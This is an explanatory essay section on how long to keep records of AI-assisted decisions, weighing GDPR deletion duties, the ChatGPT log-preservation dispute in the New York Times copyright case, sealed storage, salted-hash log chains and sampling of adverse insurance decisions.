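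The California rules cover a system's input data, its results, and data used to customise it for an employer. An instruction to "prefer candidates without career gaps" arguably falls into the last group, though an employer could object that an instruction isn't data. The rules protect only workers and applicants. If the insurer were in California and used AI to choose nurses for promotion, a nurse who was passed over could draw on four years of records, but the rules wouldn't help the patients whose stays the nurse reviews.

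### Reasons to delete

Matching every retention period to the longest claim period would have serious drawbacks, and in the EU it might be illegal. Article 5 of the GDPR allows an organisation to hold only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and to keep the data in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. If one patient in a hundred appeals, an insurer that keeps everything for six years holds the medical details of 99 people who never appeal for each one who does. Health data have extra protection, and a company can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for a serious breach of these principles.

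However, the GDPR doesn't require an insurer to destroy evidence that somebody needs. Article 5 makes the insurer responsible for showing that it complied, which is hard without records. The right to have data erased has an exception for legal claims. Under Article 18, a patient can require the insurer to keep data it no longer needs if she needs it for a claim. She has to ask before the insurer deletes the data, and Article 18 covers only data about her, so it probably wouldn't protect the system prompt.

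Prompts can also contain information about people who don't know the record exists. A nurse might type that a patient's son has been taking his mother's painkillers, and ask whether she would be safe at home. If the claim about the son is false, he can't correct it because he will never see it.

Keeping records longer also gives a thief more to steal. An insurer that reviews 100,000 stays a year holds records of about 50,000 stays at any time if it deletes them after six months, and 600,000 if it keeps them for six years. Encryption and access limits reduce the risk of theft but don't eliminate it as deletion does.

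Storage cost is a weaker argument for deleting the record. If each case contains 120 kilobytes of text, or roughly 20,000 words, a year's cases take up 12 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Securing the records, searching them and having lawyers read them cost far more.

Staff may also change their behaviour if they know somebody might read their prompts years later. A nurse who isn't sure what a test result means might stop asking, or ask a chatbot on a private phone. Either would be worse for the patient and for the reviewer, but no study appears to have measured these effects. The nearest evidence is from finance, where *Ephemerality and Managing Records in the Age of AI* (Ramsden and Loring, 2026) cites $63.1 million in penalties that the SEC announced in January 2025 against 12 firms whose staff had used unapproved channels for messages the firms had to preserve. This shows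 that people in heavily recorded workplaces use unrecorded channels, but these staff may simply have found their own phones more convenient. An insurer could test the idea by announcing different retention periods to different teams and comparing what they ask.

Ramsden and Loring, both lawyers, argue that keeping nothing can be the right result of a well-designed policy. Problems arise when an organisation can't say whether it chose not to keep a record, deleted it on schedule, couldn't get it from a vendor, or lost it despite a duty to preserve it.

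### The fight over ChatGPT's logs

A copyright lawsuit has tested the arguments for keeping and deleting records on a far larger scale. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles without permission, and other news publishers brought similar cases. They wanted ChatGPT's conversations with users as evidence that it reproduced their work. Meanwhile, OpenAI was routinely erasing some of those conversations, normally within 30 days after users deleted them.

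On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to stop deleting ChatGPT's output logs and to store separately any it would normally have erased, including chats that users had deleted themselves. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains that the order covered most ChatGPT subscriptions, but not Enterprise or Edu. It also didn't affect business customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had none of their data to preserve.

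OpenAI objected that the order made it break its promises to users on mere speculation that their chats might help the publishers. Law360 reported that District Judge Sidney Stein kept the order in force in June. Willison predicted that some paying customers might switch to competitors whose deletion policies the order didn't affect.

The duty to save new chats ended on 26 September 2025, after the two sides reached an agreement. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) required OpenAI to keep the chats it had already saved, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI also still had to save new chats from accounts linked to dozens of websites that the publishers had named. OpenAI might therefore still have a chat that a user in Boston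 deleted in June 2025, but not one that a user in Berlin deleted that month.

By then, the two sides were arguing about a second set of chats. The publishers had proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations, then asked for 120 million, and finally accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. The request for 120 million covered chats from December 2022 to November 2024, before the preservation order. In October 2025 the publishers asked for all 20 million, while OpenAI wanted to search the sample and hand over only the relevant chats. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed.

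In its appeal to Stein, OpenAI (2025) argued that removing names, contact details and identifying numbers doesn't make a conversation about someone's immigration status or finances any less private. It also pointed out that the court had refused to make the New York Times hand over its staff's chats. Users had no part in the lawsuit and no chance to object. Removing names may not hide who they are. In 2006 AOL published the searches of 650,000 unnamed users, and two Times reporters identified one of them from her searches.

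OpenAI instead proposed searching for passages from the publishers' work. The publishers estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations would be relevant, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. For the rest, the two sides could use automatic labels showing the kind of task in each conversation.

Wang accepted that users' privacy concerns were sincere but thought the safeguards were enough. The sample was a small part of tens of billions of logs, OpenAI was removing identifying details, and a court order restricted how the publishers could use the chats. She also found the unrelated chats relevant to OpenAI's defence, which relies partly on how people use ChatGPT for other things. Stein affirmed her orders on 5 January 2026. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes his finding that she had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance.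 He considered the users' privacy interest weaker than that of people whose phones the government had tapped, because users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily.

OpenAI's point about private content is hard to answer, because a person's story can identify them even without their name. But a search for copied passages can't show how else people use ChatGPT, and the publishers would have had to rely on OpenAI's labels to challenge OpenAI's account of that use.

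The sample was difficult to use. In a July 2026 motion asking the court to penalise OpenAI, News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI kept deleting chats despite the preservation order, and that deletions and processing errors led it to replace about a tenth of the chats they had selected. OpenAI's first version had 19 billion redactions, about 950 per conversation, and the plaintiffs quote Wang calling the data "unusable". OpenAI produced a less redacted version a week before the deadline for gathering evidence, but some of the publishers' own names were still missing.

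In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* says that the company complied with the order for the 20 million chats and that the restrictions on them protect users. The court does not appear to have ruled on the July motion yet.

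The dispute also shows that a company can keep a record and still struggle to find anything in it. OpenAI compresses old conversations and can then see little more than details such as their dates. It told the court that it couldn't search the text without first unpacking billions of chats. The publishers say it already had searchable copies of tens of millions. An insurer can avoid this problem by filing each exchange under the patient's case number. It should also check what its privacy software removes, because a tool that deletes numbers to protect patients could easily remove the deadline from an instruction such as "Find grounds for discharge by day 14."

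### Keeping some parts longer

An insurer could keep different parts of the record for different periods, such as ten years for its standing instructions and six months for each patient's notes and the nurse's questions. Keeping the system prompt creates little privacy risk because it normally contains no personal data and one copy covers thousands of patients. When the family appeals after eight months, the reviewer would find the day-14 instruction and the name of whoever approved it, but not the nurse's questions or the notes the assistant had received. The reviewer therefore couldn't rerun the decision exactly and could only test it approximately, using the rehabilitation facility's file.

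Ezell and colleagues propose keeping full logs for a default period and extending it if an incident needs investigating. They would also allow longer storage from the start in riskier settings, such as when an agent helps people make financial decisions. They base the proposal on Anthropic's policy at the time. The company normally stored prompts and answers for 30 days but could keep them for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules.

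Extending the retention period works if the case is flagged before its record is deleted. Software may flag a request for help with a weapon within seconds, but a bad discharge recommendation can be hard to tell from a good one until the patient falls. It is safer to keep the record of every high-stakes case until the time to appeal has passed, though an insurer could weaken this rule by classing most of its decisions as routine.

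Sealed storage guards against curious staff or managers reading the records. The insurer encrypts each case and gives the key to an outside body, which releases it only for an appeal or an official investigation. Destroying the key later makes every copy unreadable, including forgotten backups. A sealed record still counts as personal data, though, and a court can order it opened. Losing the key by accident in effect deletes the record. A patient who doesn't know that the insurer used AI also has no reason to ask for the record.

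### Deleting text from a hash chain

Deletion seems to conflict with a tamper-evident log. If a chained entry contains the text of the nurse's question, deleting that text makes the entry impossible to verify, and a reviewer can't tell lawful deletion from tampering.

The solution is to keep the text outside the chain. The chained entry contains only the text's salted hash, the time and other details such as the model version. When the insurer deletes the text, every hash in the chain remains valid. Racioppi uses this method for sensitive details in Mandato's log, so that an organisation doesn't have to store personal data in bulk to prove something later.

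If the family's lawyer later produces a copy of the exchange, the reviewer can check it against the salted hash. If nobody kept a copy, the reviewer learns only that some text once existed.

Someone also has to keep the salt, the random number that the software hashed with the text. But if the deleted field said either "discharge" or "extend", anyone with the salt and the hash can try both words and see which one matches. The insurer hasn't really deleted a field that short until it destroys its salt as well. It could send the patient a copy of the exchange and the salt with the decision letter, then destroy its own copies. The patient can then prove what happened, but only if she keeps both.

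The insurer should also log the deletion, with the date, the reason and the name of whoever authorised it. That would answer Ramsden and Loring's question about why a record is missing.

### Recording every case or only some

Ezell and colleagues want complete records by default, while Ramsden and Loring would sort AI material by its value and let the less valuable material be deleted. One way to sort it is to keep the records of every decision that goes against someone, plus a random sample of the others.

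Suppose the insurer reviews 100,000 stays a year. The assistant recommends discharge in 12,000 of them, and the nurses accept 9,600 of those recommendations. The insurer ends payment in those 9,600 cases and no others. If it keeps the records of all 9,600 and of 5% of the other 90,400, it stores 14,120 cases instead of 100,000. The privacy benefit is large, and every patient whose payment stopped still has a full record.

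Keeping only a sample of the favourable decisions can mislead the reviewer. The 2,400 rejected recommendations led to longer stays, so only about 120 of their records remain. A reviewer who counted the stored cases would conclude that nurses accepted 99% of discharge recommendations, when the true figure was 80%. To correct this, the reviewer has to know the sampling rate and count each sampled case 20 times. The sample could also miss a rare fault. If a software error affected 20 of the favourable decisions, there is a 36% chance that the sample would include none of them.

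The insurer also has to record every case at first, because it doesn't know which decisions will be adverse until the nurse makes them. Random selection has to be automatic, or somebody could leave out the embarrassing cases.

Deciding what counts as adverse is harder. If a doctor asks for 20 more days and the insurer allows five, the insurer's software may label that an approval. The hospital risk score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied disadvantaged patients by failing to flag them for extra help. Nobody had refused them anything, so a rule that kept only refusals and a small sample would have discarded most of their records.
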